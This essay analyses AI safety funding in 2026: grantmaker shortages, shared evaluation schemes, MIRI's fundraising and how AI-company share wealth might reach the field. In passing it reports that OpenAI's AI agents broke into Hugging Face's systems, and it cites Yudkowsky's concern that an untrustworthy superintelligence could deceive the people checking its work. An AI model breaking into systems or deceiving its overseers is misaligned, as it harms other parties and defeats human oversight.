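| Share that turn out well | 80% | 65% |
| Good grants | 16 | 26 |
| Bad grants | 4 | 14 |

If bad grants only waste money, and money is plentiful, quick review is better because it produces ten more good grants. If a bad grant does as much harm as a good one does good, the two methods tie, each with a net benefit equal to 12 good grants. If bad grants are more harmful than that, careful review is better. A funder can therefore review a student's stipend quickly but take more care over a political campaign. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash, or poor research that discredited a promising approach.

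Coefficient Giving has sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first talking to Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for his institute, which aims to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. It has also begun to make much larger grants, including $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation, and more than $70 million to Redwood Research. With the $68 million for Epoch AI, the three grants total almost $300 million.

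In August 2026 Coefficient committed about as much to AI safety as in all of 2025, and it cannot have had anything like twelve times as many grantmakers. This weakens the claim that money must sit unspent without more staff. Coefficient still describes staff time as the main limit on its impact. That may well be true of how many separate projects it can examine or create, but Coefficient can give away more money through large grants to a few trusted groups without many more people.

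Readers also asked whether Coefficient could lower its hiring standard, for instance by hiring runners-up. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that too few candidates usually met the standard and managers had little time to train those who fell short. One reader answered that he should hire more managers. Mendel expected to lower the standard slightly but feared "diffuse long-term negative effects" from going further. He admitted that his team might be making the wrong trade-off.

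The spring hiring round showed how easily such appeals mislead people. Muehlhauser announced that Coefficient had extended the deadline because of "insufficient applications". An applicant later posted their rejection email under his announcement. According to the email, there were more than 1,500 applications, and the strongest candidates had meaningful experience of AI safety or a related field and had proposed good projects. The applicant concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary. That doesn't follow, but Muehlhauser could have said what kinds of people he lacked instead of asking for more applications.

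Coefficient announced in September that it was "hiring aggressively", yet by 15 October its careers page listed no open roles. It may have been training its new recruits. If so, experienced staff who could supervise them were scarcer than recruits, which fits Hazell's account. There is good evidence of a shortage of people who can set a strategy, recruit founders and train other grantmakers, but much weaker evidence of a shortage of people who can judge an application sensibly.

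### Faster and shared evaluation

Several experiments in 2026 aim to make better use of the people who can judge applications. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, now offers "rapid grants" of up to $20,000. Applying takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. Manifund reports that by 1 November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants, almost all of them this year, totalling $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each on average. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants in the 16 months to April 2023, with a median response time of 29 days. In September Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers over to BlueDot.

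BlueDot has shown that a funder can make many small decisions quickly. It is too early to know how many of its grantees will do useful work. Small grants also cannot use up much money. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution was about 17 times the total of BlueDot's 1,276 grants.

A smaller trial had the opposite problem. The website grantmaking.ai, housed under Manifund, had $1 million to give. It received 581 applications and screened out 143. Reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 received money, about $30,000 each. If the other 58 endorsements were sound, this round had more than enough evaluation but too little money.

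Lightcone Commons is the most ambitious attempt to share evaluators among donors. Oliver Habryka, who had worked on the software behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, announced it in July 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a system in which each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them. Donors can also rank projects, or rank the evaluators whose judgement they want to follow. When two donors want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

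Suppose a donor with $6 million wants to give a project at most $100,000, and another with $2 million wants to give it at most $150,000.

1. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first donor pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000.
2. The first donor stops there, and the second pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

Each has then paid $75,000. Without such a rule, each might have waited for the other to pay, or both might have investigated the same project separately. Habryka suggests that a donor needs about 10 hours to choose which evaluators to trust and about 50 hours to choose projects directly.

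Donors pay a fee of 5 per cent on top of their grants, of which 2 percentage points go to the evaluators. Habryka originally expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round, but the expected total rose to about $45 million. At the full rate on $45 million, the 15 evaluators would share $900,000, an average of $60,000 each, for at least 40 to 50 hours of work. This arrangement might attract people who will not leave research for a full-time grantmaking job. A critic of Coefficient had sent it the names of about ten people who the critic thought understood the hardest technical problems better than most of its grantmakers. Many of them did not want to leave their current work but would be interested in making grants alongside it.

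Lightcone Commons has decided its first round of grants, though it will take much longer to learn whether they were good. The arrangement gives evaluators a reason to please donors, because they earn more when donors entrust them with more money. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, worried in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that taking part might distort the information he and other evaluators receive, though this had not happened to him at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Applicants to the first round had to wait at least two months after the deadline. Habryka hopes to move to monthly rounds and cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

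Both systems also let some people make quick grants alone. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, around 40 "speculators" each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give between rounds. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Lightcone Commons reimburses its equivalent grantors if the next round also funds the project. Grantors whose choices others later approve therefore have more left to give than those who back projects nobody else wants to fund.

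### Finding founders and training grantmakers

Shared evaluation helps less with active grantmaking. Coefficient has tried to spread that work over more people by advertising for recruiters to help its programme teams headhunt founders (*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*). In September 2026 it also launched Project Tailwind, a public call for people to start AI safety organisations. Coefficient lists projects it wants and offers from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for a large organisation.

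Kim proposes separating planning projects from running them. An applicant now has to work out what the field needs, design a project and be the right person to run it, and a grantmaker has to judge all three at once. If specialists published finished plans, the grantmaker would only need to decide whether a particular person could carry one out. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, whether or not the author intends to run the project, and then helps to find a leader. Atlas Computing, a non-profit, is recruiting people to look for neglected problems full time.

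This would make better use of people who can see what is missing but would be poor managers, but somebody would still have to find the leader. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post who had worked with start-up incubators thought founding one organisation was usually more effective than getting others to found two or three. The commenter argued that a vision is hard to pass on, and that anyone able enough to carry it out is probably already doing something just as good.

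Kim is also developing a course with BlueDot on the basics of AI safety grantmaking. Another reader suggested that beginners start with very small grants and that funders give larger budgets to those who choose well. This would test judgement better than an application form, but funders may have to wait a year or more to see how the grants turn out. Until then, new grantmakers will need experienced ones to check their decisions.

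## Is knowledge the missing input?

New grantmakers can learn from experience only if someone can eventually tell which of their grants were good. Some people in AI safety doubt that anyone can. They think neither money nor people will help much while nobody knows which research would make advanced AI safe. In the worked example, their view corresponds to a multiplier close to zero.

### Yudkowsky on very large sums

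Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, has put this view bluntly. His subject is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. In a September 2021 chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, someone asked how he felt about the growth of the safety community. "Very grim," he replied. He thought almost everyone was avoiding the hardest problems, and that more money "just produces more low-quality work".

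He was more specific the following June in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that a billion dollars put into the field "would produce mostly noise". He thought researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper, rather than the ones he considered lethal. He also thought the field could not recognise real progress, so funders could not direct money towards it. One LessWrong commenter went further, estimating that funding for alignment research has made matters slightly worse, because published insights also help people who are making AI more capable.

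Yudkowsky did not think a funder could solve this problem by paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each. People who earned their reputations in fields where results can be checked quickly might do worse in alignment, where they can't, and neither they nor the funder could tell good alignment work from bad. He was slightly more hopeful about promising large payments to people after they had done good work. A judge would still have to recognise that work, but assessing a finished result is often easier than predicting one.

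In 2023 he said on the podcast Bankless, according to the *Full Transcript*, that the saner organisations had uses for money but not really "scalable" ones. With a billion dollars, he might pay people to leave AI development and move to "the equivalent of an island somewhere". He wasn't sure what he would do with another $50 million. MIRI would hold the money until it found a helpful use for it, as it was doing with a large cryptocurrency donation.

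Yudkowsky's view is partly about talent too. In the 2021 chat he named Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher he disagreed with, as one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas. "If we had another 10 of him, something might go right," he said. Yudkowsky has also proposed making people more intelligent. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), he mainly hopes that very smart people would then solve alignment. If so, the field lacks the knowledge because it lacks people who could produce it, and his position amounts to a claim that talent is extremely short.

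### Why MIRI stopped asking for money and started again

MIRI ran a fundraiser in 2019, when it was still expanding its research team, and did not run another for six years. Its newsletter *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports limited progress in the research its leaders had been most excited about, which had begun in 2017. According to the newsletter, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that this work had "largely failed". MIRI also announced there that it would not hold a fundraiser that winter, but said this was because its funding was good.

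MIRI dropped plans for another fundraiser because it had just over two years of reserves (MIRI 2024), and it later attributed the whole gap in its fundraising to generous gifts in 2020 and 2021 (MIRI 2025). A lack of promising research probably contributed too. MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, after it scaled back. If it had known what research to fund, it could have spent those gifts sooner.

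In December 2025 MIRI asked the public for money again, this time mainly to pay for one team warning people about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and another working out how governments could halt its development. It continued only a small amount of in-house alignment research. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026 and wanted two years' spending in reserve. It had $10 million, so it set out to raise $6 million. It was unsure, partly because of its budget, whether to hire one or two more people for communications or many more.

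MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI had lacked alignment research it thought worth buying, but it could use more money once it chose a different goal. The claim that nobody knows what to buy is therefore strongest for technical research and much weaker for public advocacy and policy.

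### Proposals for spending far more

In 2021 a LessWrong user asked what people would do with $1 billion for AI safety. One participant thought the biggest problem was taste, because a donor had to distinguish useful work from useless projects run by people skilled at collecting grants. The participant then sketched a ten-year budget, which comes to the following totals.

| Use | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|
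| Grants to existing groups | $20 million |
| A new research organisation of up to 50 people | $50 million |
| Courses, textbooks and student grants | $60 million |
| Staff to look for other opportunities | $30 million |
| Preparing to use large amounts of computing | $4 million |
| Reserve for computing | $100 million to $200 million |
| Reserve for opportunities not yet found | $300 million |

The total is between $564 million and $664 million, in line with the participant's estimate that about 60 per cent of the billion could be put to good use. Without the two reserves, it is only $164 million, or about $16 million a year. The participant might have put the rest into a large non-profit that turned ordinary philosophers, mathematicians and engineers into alignment workers, but worried that bad ideas would become popular there. Coefficient Giving's technical team alone expected to grant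 more than eight times $16 million in 2025, so funders have since found much more they consider worth paying for.

Steiner (2021), in *How to turn money into AI safety?*, looked for the bottlenecks between donations and research. A newcomer needs training, some proof of skill, and then a job at one of a few organisations, which can grow only as fast as they can supervise new staff. A new organisation needs a grant, but grantmakers who lack time to investigate rely on reputation, which a new organisation doesn't have. The number of organisations therefore grows mainly when researchers join one, build a reputation and leave to found another. Steiner concluded that a field has to start growing early to be large later.

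He made six proposals:

1. Write courses and textbooks.
2. Set up training posts of two to five years inside research organisations.
3. Expand existing organisations.
4. Persuade people with strong reputations to found new ones.
5. Urge established groups to grow.
6. Have founders without a reputation start with services that a funder can easily check, such as a hotel for people doing useful work.

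In 2023 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum called for much larger projects, because they thought useful alignment research might require ability so rare that the field should spend heavily to find and create it, much as the American government had spent freely on its best mathematicians and physicists. The suggestions included a guaranteed income for everyone working only on alignment, a low-rent town for them all, a network of universities, genetic engineering and an enforced worldwide halt to large AI training runs. A cheaper suggestion was an office to check alignment researchers' results and put them into formal mathematics.

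Funders have tried most proposals that extend existing institutions, but few that don't. Chen (2026), in *Sixteen schemes for AI safety*, still listed a university, a good research journal and a "Nobel Prize" for the field among his ideas. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that human enhancement deserves much more investment than it gets.

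| Proposal | What has come of it |
|---|---|
| Courses | BlueDot Impact and others train newcomers |
| Training posts of two to five years | Many fellowships, but most last only months |
| Larger research organisations | Tried, for instance with Coefficient's grant to Resolution |
| New groups led by people with strong reputations | Tried, for instance at Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians |
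| Guaranteed income for alignment researchers | Temporary grants only |
| A university for the field | Still a proposal in June 2026 |
| A halt to large training runs | No halt, though MIRI has drafted an international agreement |
| Payment after good work | Small experiments, but no large standing prize |

The experiments in the last row include impact markets, in which investors pay for a project and a later funder buys the results if they are good. Manifund lists them among its own trials in *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025). A very large prize would need an exact description of the winning result. Karnofsky's *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century* lists as an open question which alignment result would deserve a $1 billion prize, and nobody seems to have offered one.

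People are still asking how to spend very large sums. CEA, which runs the Effective Altruism Forum, cross-posted an essay that begins by arguing that scaling up today's fellowships and research groups won't be enough.

### Telling a shortage of knowledge from a shortage of talent

Steiner remarked that he had barely needed to mention the content of the research. One commenter thought this was the plan's flaw. The commenter argued that nobody knew what the textbook should contain or which skills to teach, and that organisations could not absorb more people because they did not understand the problem well enough to divide it into parts. By contrast, someone from a university safety laboratory wrote that it had projects more than a year old waiting for engineers and computing power.

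These two replies suggest a test. If talent is missing, able people who join existing research plans should achieve a lot, but if knowledge is missing, they should achieve little. Surveys that compare a hire with a donation cannot settle this, because the multiplier affects both equally. The test therefore needs a measure of what the research achieves, but Steiner has written that AI safety has no public benchmark "that people really believe in".

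MIRI's research push of 2020 and 2021 is one case that fits a shortage of knowledge. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee described it as an ambitious project in which many people worked on a speculative idea, and said it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". But this was a single idea, and the employee still considered it the right bet. The employee also thought MIRI's Agent Foundations team, which worked on the basic theory of agents, had produced a lot of good research.

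Evidence from 2025 and 2026 looks better for the talent view. As the field grew, Coefficient's own assessment of its technical grants and MATS mentors' ratings of fellows did not get noticeably worse. Existing plans can evidently occupy more people without an obvious fall in quality. However, a mentor's rating mostly reflects how well a fellow carried out a project, and a project can go well without bringing anyone closer to making a superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky's complaint was that the field picks goals it can reach, so he would expect good ratings too.

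Attendees at the February 2026 summit on existential risk disagreed about what the field's research had achieved. Some thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic if the models were more capable. The two groups would rate the same research very differently because they disagree about whether success with today's models will carry over to much stronger ones.

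The test has no agreed result, but it weakens the strongest version of the knowledge claim. Coefficient still sees promising projects to fund, and even MIRI has found things to spend money on. It is still quite possible that nobody knows which technical research would be enough. Tsimerman's institute could test Yudkowsky's prediction about geniuses from other fields more directly, if someone decides beforehand what would count as great alignment work.

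### Varied attempts and popular approaches

Knowledge comes from research, and researchers need salaries. Another commenter on Steiner's post argued that a field that doesn't understand its problem should send many people in different directions. They would not need supervisors, who are scarce, or a standard textbook. They might do better without a textbook, since a shared curriculum would lead them all to see the problem in the same way. The commenter suggested a tournament in which some people make proposals, others try to break them and judges choose the winners.

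An invented example shows how much variety matters. Suppose each distinct approach has a 1 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, and one team is enough to try it.

chance that at least one approach works = 1 − 0.99^(number of approaches)

With five approaches, the chance that at least one works is 4.9 per cent, and with 100 it is 63 per cent. If 100 new teams join a field with five approaches and all of them copy one of the five, the chance stays at 4.9 per cent. If one new team in ten brings a new approach, the chance rises to 14 per cent. In practice, copying can still help, because a second team may succeed where the first one failed. But the formula also assumes that people will recognise the approach that works, which Yudkowsky doubts.

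The commenter who had objected to Steiner's plan agreed that many small teams made sense at the scale of 2021, but thought large sums would spoil the approach because, without a good measure of success, researchers would compete to impress whoever controlled the money. The advocate of variety replied that scarce money makes this competition worse. Each rejection gives a researcher more reason to propose what funders seem to like, whereas someone with an unconditional income can do whatever seems best.

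Money is plentiful in 2026, but fellowships reject most applicants and assign those they accept to established researchers, so much of the growth probably goes into existing plans. People with unusual plans can also struggle to find support. After MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team in 2024, one of its researchers, abramdemski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for over a month and had applied for grants but not yet secured any. BlueDot's rapid grants are closer to what the advocate of variety wanted, but they are only large enough to fund a first look at an idea, not years of work on it.

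### Research by AI systems

The field is further divided over hopes that AI systems will do alignment research. If AI systems can do it, donors could buy research by paying for computing, and progress would depend less on a few unusual people. Some memos at the 2026 summit treated this as a workable strategy, while others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. In the 2021 chat, one participant suggested that people with AI assistance could check a system's arguments even if they could not have produced them. Yudkowsky answered that an untrustworthy superintelligence could fool them, so they would need a reason to trust it before reading its arguments. The participant then proposed starting with weaker systems and automating only tasks that people already knew how to check. Yudkowsky thought this would take decades longer than a careless approach,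 which somebody else would take first.

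## Can the field absorb the new money from AI companies?

Research by AI systems would let donors buy progress without first finding people to hire, and some donors will soon have much more to spend. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and about half its staff have promised shares to charity, and the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. So far very little of this wealth has gone to AI safety.

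### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

The table values each promise at the offer price of $83 a share, using figures that *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) collects from Anthropic's filings and the press.

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, 5 per cent of the company | about $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by staff | about $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
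| Anthropic's match of those shares | about $46 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| 80 per cent of the seven founders' shares | $112 billion | By November 2027, some of them earlier |

The two middle figures are press estimates. Anthropic adds three shares for every one that longer-serving staff pledge but only one for every one that newer staff pledge, so each share that later recruits pledge will bring charities less. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg treats the match as a cost to the company's other owners.

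The founders' pledge is the largest item and the least certain. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. All four values move with the share price. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell 21 per cent in three days of trading, closing at $87.64 on 23 November.

Staff can put their shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the recipients later, with no legal deadline. According to Fortune (2026), Americans hold over $300 billion in such accounts and pay out about a quarter of it each year.

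### From Ransohoff's estimate to a budget for AI safety

The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI. In May, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued the stake at about $220 billion, but in October *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put it at about $130 billion. The first figure implies that OpenAI is worth about $850 billion and the second $500 billion, so the lower one probably relies on an older valuation. On either figure, the $1 billion or more that the foundation plans to spend this year is less than 1 per cent of its stake.

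Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy across all causes. Smith reports that Ransohoff expected about $370 billion in new charitable assets, mainly from the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI, so the lower end of her range assumes that donors give away a tenth of those assets each year.

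That would be unusually fast. One contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* noted that wealthy people gave only about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year after earlier booms, and thought Ransohoff's estimate could be far too high or far too low. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes, but he expects donors who think AI is dangerous to feel more urgency.

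The next table shows how much depends on the rate of giving. It assumes that 5 per cent of the money goes to AI safety, a round number that no donor has promised. The last column divides by $47 million, the amount each grant investigator on Coefficient Giving's technical team handled in 2025.

| Share of $370 billion given each year | All causes | AI safety | Investigators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
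| 1.5 per cent, as after earlier booms | $5.6 billion | $280 million | about 6 |
| 10 per cent, as Ransohoff assumed | $37 billion | $1.85 billion | about 40 |
| 25 per cent, as in donor-advised funds | $93 billion | $4.6 billion | about 100 |

The first row is only a rough guide, because the old rate describes giving from private wealth, not from money already set aside for charity. In the middle row, AI safety would get nearly twice what Coefficient plans to commit in 2026, in addition to that commitment. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, and $1.85 billion a year would match that in under three years. The 40 investigators would nearly double the 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers that Hazell counted worldwide, though funders could manage with fewer if they made larger grants.

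### How little has gone to AI safety so far

Anthropic's own gifts suggest that a 5 per cent share is far from certain. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps non-profits use AI, $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and $40 million for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the last is for AI safety as the field understands it, and it is a tenth of the other three combined.

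The Public Benefit Fund may not change this much. Bradley Olson reports that Anthropic says its AI safety research will continue inside the company and that the new fund is meant for other giving, possibly including help for workers who lose out from AI. Money that Anthropic spends on its own research does not help independent groups pay salaries.

The staff and founders are more promising. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives, and Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. A few such donors could exceed the 5 per cent. But other causes are ready to compete for the money. In July Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected more donors to support global health.

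Global development can also take in far more money. A post listed in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* argues that the field could use $50 billion a year effectively. GiveDirectly, for instance, needs few specialists to send cash to poor households. Even so, Pollard reports that it spent months looking for bottlenecks. Recipients need mobile phones to get the money, so GiveDirectly raised investment this year to supply many more phones at about $15 each. AI safety has nothing as easy to expand as cash transfers, so it has more reason to prepare for new money.

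### Salaries and computing

If AI safety got an extra $1.85 billion a year, it could not soon spend most of it on salaries. At a full cost of $300,000 each, the money would pay for about 6,200 people, but extending McAleese's headcounts to 2026 gives only about 1,400 in the whole field. At its recent growth of 40 per cent a year, the field would take more than four years to reach 6,200.

In the first year, growth at that rate would add 560 people and cost $168 million. Giving each technical researcher the $200,000 raise considered earlier would cost another $120 million. The total of $288 million is less than a sixth of the new money.

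The field can spend much more on computing, because a funder can rent it without waiting for new researchers to finish their training. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets as well as higher salaries. But extra computing for the same researchers has diminishing returns. In the hypothetical field from the first section, five times as much uncommitted money with no new researchers would raise output by only 62 per cent.

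Research by AI systems could change this, because computing would replace researchers and not just equip them. Spending would then be limited by how much of the AI's work people can check. Suppose a proposed result costs $20,000 in computing and a researcher can properly check 50 a year. Each researcher can then use $1 million of computing a year, and 200 researchers can use $200 million. If software checked the proofs and researchers only had to decide whether each theorem was worth proving, one person might handle 500 results a year. The same 200 people could then use $2 billion, slightly more than all the new money.

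These numbers are invented, but they show why some funders are interested in mathematical work on alignment, where a computer can check at least part of the result. They don't show whether the theorems would help. A correct proof about an unrealistic model of AI could use up money without making any real system safer, and Yudkowsky would expect many such proofs.

### The grant to Resolution

Coefficient has already made one large grant of this kind, giving $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 and led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution announced the grant in July. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

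According to Resolution, $108 million of the grant is fixed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Resolution plans to bring leading researchers together and have AI systems do part of the theoretical work. It argues that the best models can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists have better ways of checking results than researchers who try to raise scores on experiments. It will use the computing to run AI models and do small and medium-sized experiments, but not to train large models.

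The condition on the $52 million is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty about how much money can be used well. Resolution can make ambitious plans, and Coefficient can keep some of the money if Resolution can't hire enough suitable people. But tying money to successful hiring gives Resolution a reason to lower its standards, so Coefficient needs to look at whom Resolution hires as well as how many.

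Resolution pays well above non-profit and academic norms, though it won't match the equity that AI companies offer. Its hiring will therefore partly test the pay objection discussed earlier, depending on how many recruits come from outside AI safety. Resolution also intends to pass some of the grant to outside researchers and to shared services for the field.

Using $1.85 billion in a year would take between 11 and 12 new grants of this size. The field probably doesn't have a dozen more research leaders who are ready to start a large organisation and aren't already running one. Coefficient thinks many staff at AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and the Anthropic listing may make that easier. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares, and some could then afford to work for a non-profit salary or none. If 1 per cent left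 to do independent safety work, the field would gain 53 people, many of them with experience it lacks. But Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion in the listing and can spend some of it on persuading employees to stay.

### Political advocacy

Attendees at the February 2026 summit most often named advocacy as an area needing significantly more resources. Advocacy groups can quickly spend tens of millions of dollars on advertising, polling and campaign staff, and they don't need alignment researchers to do it. But most of the promised money can't easily pay for political work.

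US law forbids private foundations and donor-advised funds from paying for election campaigns, and heavily taxes what foundations spend on lobbying. Foundations can pay for policy research and give general support to charities that do some lobbying. Anthropic set up its Public Benefit Fund as an ordinary company, which avoids the limits on foundations, but it has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country.

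Political money therefore has to come mainly from companies or from what individuals have left after tax. The $40 million campaigning gift that Canelakes lists, for example, went to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that has also supported candidates through allied political committees. A newly rich employee who puts everything into a donor-advised fund gets the tax deduction and the company's match, but can't then use that money to support a group like Public First Action. Donors who care most about legislation might do better to keep some shares out of the matching programme, even though they would lose the match and the deduction on the shares they used for political giving.

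Most of the staff's shares will become available too late for the 2026 midterm elections but well before the 2028 elections. Political groups can use the time in between to find staff and candidates.

### Spending early or pacing the money

Coefficient has decided to spend early, mainly because AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. It also expects new donors, and wants the field to have strong organisations by the time they start giving. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient thinks money today is worth more to them than the same money in two years.

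Suppose two organisations each start with 20 staff, one in 2026 and the other in 2027, and both grow by 50 per cent a year, which they can do without losing quality. By 2029 the first would have about 68 people and the second 45. To catch up by then, the second would have had to start with 30 people, and a donor who came late might not be able to find the extra ten at any price.

The argument for spreading the money over several years is that a field has only so many managers, and they can train only so many people at once. If AI safety could expand its philanthropic budget by 50 per cent a year from $1 billion in 2026, it would take between two and three years to reach $2.85 billion, the total with the extra $1.85 billion. Giving the full amount in 2027 would lower the value of each dollar and might cause a squeeze like the one that followed the NIH's boom.

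Nobody knows the true limit, and 50 per cent may be too low. Coefficient's commitments to AI safety have grown about sixfold in two years, and its staff do not think the quality of their technical grants had fallen by late 2025. But many of the largest grants were made in 2026, too recently to judge. A donor who waited a year or two would learn something from their results.

How long to wait also depends on what the money is for. A new organisation or a training scheme for managers takes years to mature, so it should get money early. Computing for routine experiments can wait more easily, since later AI models will probably do more useful work for the same price. Waiting has no such advantage if the decisive period comes before those models.

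Pollard quotes Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Coefficient can already promise money in stages, as it did with Resolution. New donors could do the same by announcing a multi-year budget and releasing each year's money once a group has hired well. Grantees would then have the time they need and wouldn't have to spend everything in the first year.

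### A fall in AI share prices

Much of this planning assumes that AI companies stay valuable. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is a list of questions that Austin Chen of Manifund wrote for a strategy summit in October and published after the listing, with replies from about five people. The first question is how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies are to lose something like 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person reported an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, but would have guessed higher themselves. Another suggested getting a proper forecast from AI systems, which they considered better than people at forecasting.

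A 10 per cent chance of an 80 per cent fall in share prices means an average loss of only 8 per cent, but grantees would have to cope with the full fall if it happened. If giving fell in line with share prices, the $1.85 billion a year would become $370 million, and groups that had hired in expectation of the larger sum would have to lay people off.

Other donors might not be able to help. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also depend heavily on AI investments. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna invested early in Anthropic and moved their stake to a non-profit last year, according to a spokesperson whom Pollard cites. This stops them from profiting personally, but the non-profit would still have less to give if the shares fell. If half of Anthropic's staff donated, the field would gain about 2,600 new donors and depend less on one couple's judgement. But as long as they all held the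 same shares, they could all lose their money at the same time. FTX's failure had a similar effect on a smaller scale.

One of Chen's respondents thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had slowed down. That is reasonable if the shares fall because AI stops improving. But investors could also lose money while the models keep getting better, for example if competition drives down prices or, in Chen's example, a government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a rival's chatbot. The field would then have less money and just as much work to do.

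Donors can reduce this risk without rushing their grants, because selling shares and giving money away are separate decisions. A charity that receives shares in spring 2027 can sell them at once, put the proceeds into safer assets and spend them over five years. It would miss any further rise in the share price, which could be large. Anthropic employees had told one of Chen's respondents that a slump in AI would bring down the whole economy. If so, cash and government bonds would protect a grant budget better than a broad share fund.

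### Donors and the companies that made them rich

Share prices could also influence which projects get money. Suppose a proposed law would make AI safer but lower Anthropic's share price by 5 per cent. The Public Benefit Fund, the staff's pledged shares and the match would together lose about $7 billion, roughly 170 times what Anthropic has given Public First Action. Even someone who planned to give every share to charity would have a reason to hope the law failed, because other good causes would get less money.

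The problem is clearest when a funder investigates the company its money comes from. Redwood Research, which Coefficient supports, was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Money from AI shares may pay for more investigations when the industry is doing well and fewer after a crash, when companies may be tempted to cut spending on safety.

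The OpenAI Foundation is in an even more awkward position. When Californian health insurers gave up their non-profit status in the 1990s, their charitable assets went to separately governed foundations, such as the California Endowment. OpenAI restructured differently, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports one critic's concern that the foundation remains closely tied to the company. The foundation also has the unusual power to appoint OpenAI's board. It could use that power to demand safer conduct from the company, which might do more good than its grants, but its own wealth would fall if safety measures hurt the business.

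There is some evidence that donors can resist this pressure. Moskovitz gave $10 million to MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, although a halt would presumably reduce Anthropic's value. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action supports rules that could bind Anthropic itself, though a company may favour rules that burden its rivals more. Berger told Smith that philanthropy has a natural role in setting limits on AI because, with companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

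Coefficient's support for Redwood is weaker evidence than it seems because the investigation was of OpenAI. Stronger evidence would be people with Anthropic shares paying for an equally thorough investigation of Anthropic and letting the investigators publish whatever they found. Donors who sold their shares would no longer have a financial interest in the result, but they might still trust former colleagues and prefer the kind of research they used to do. Groups that oppose Anthropic's approach will therefore need some donors who never worked there.
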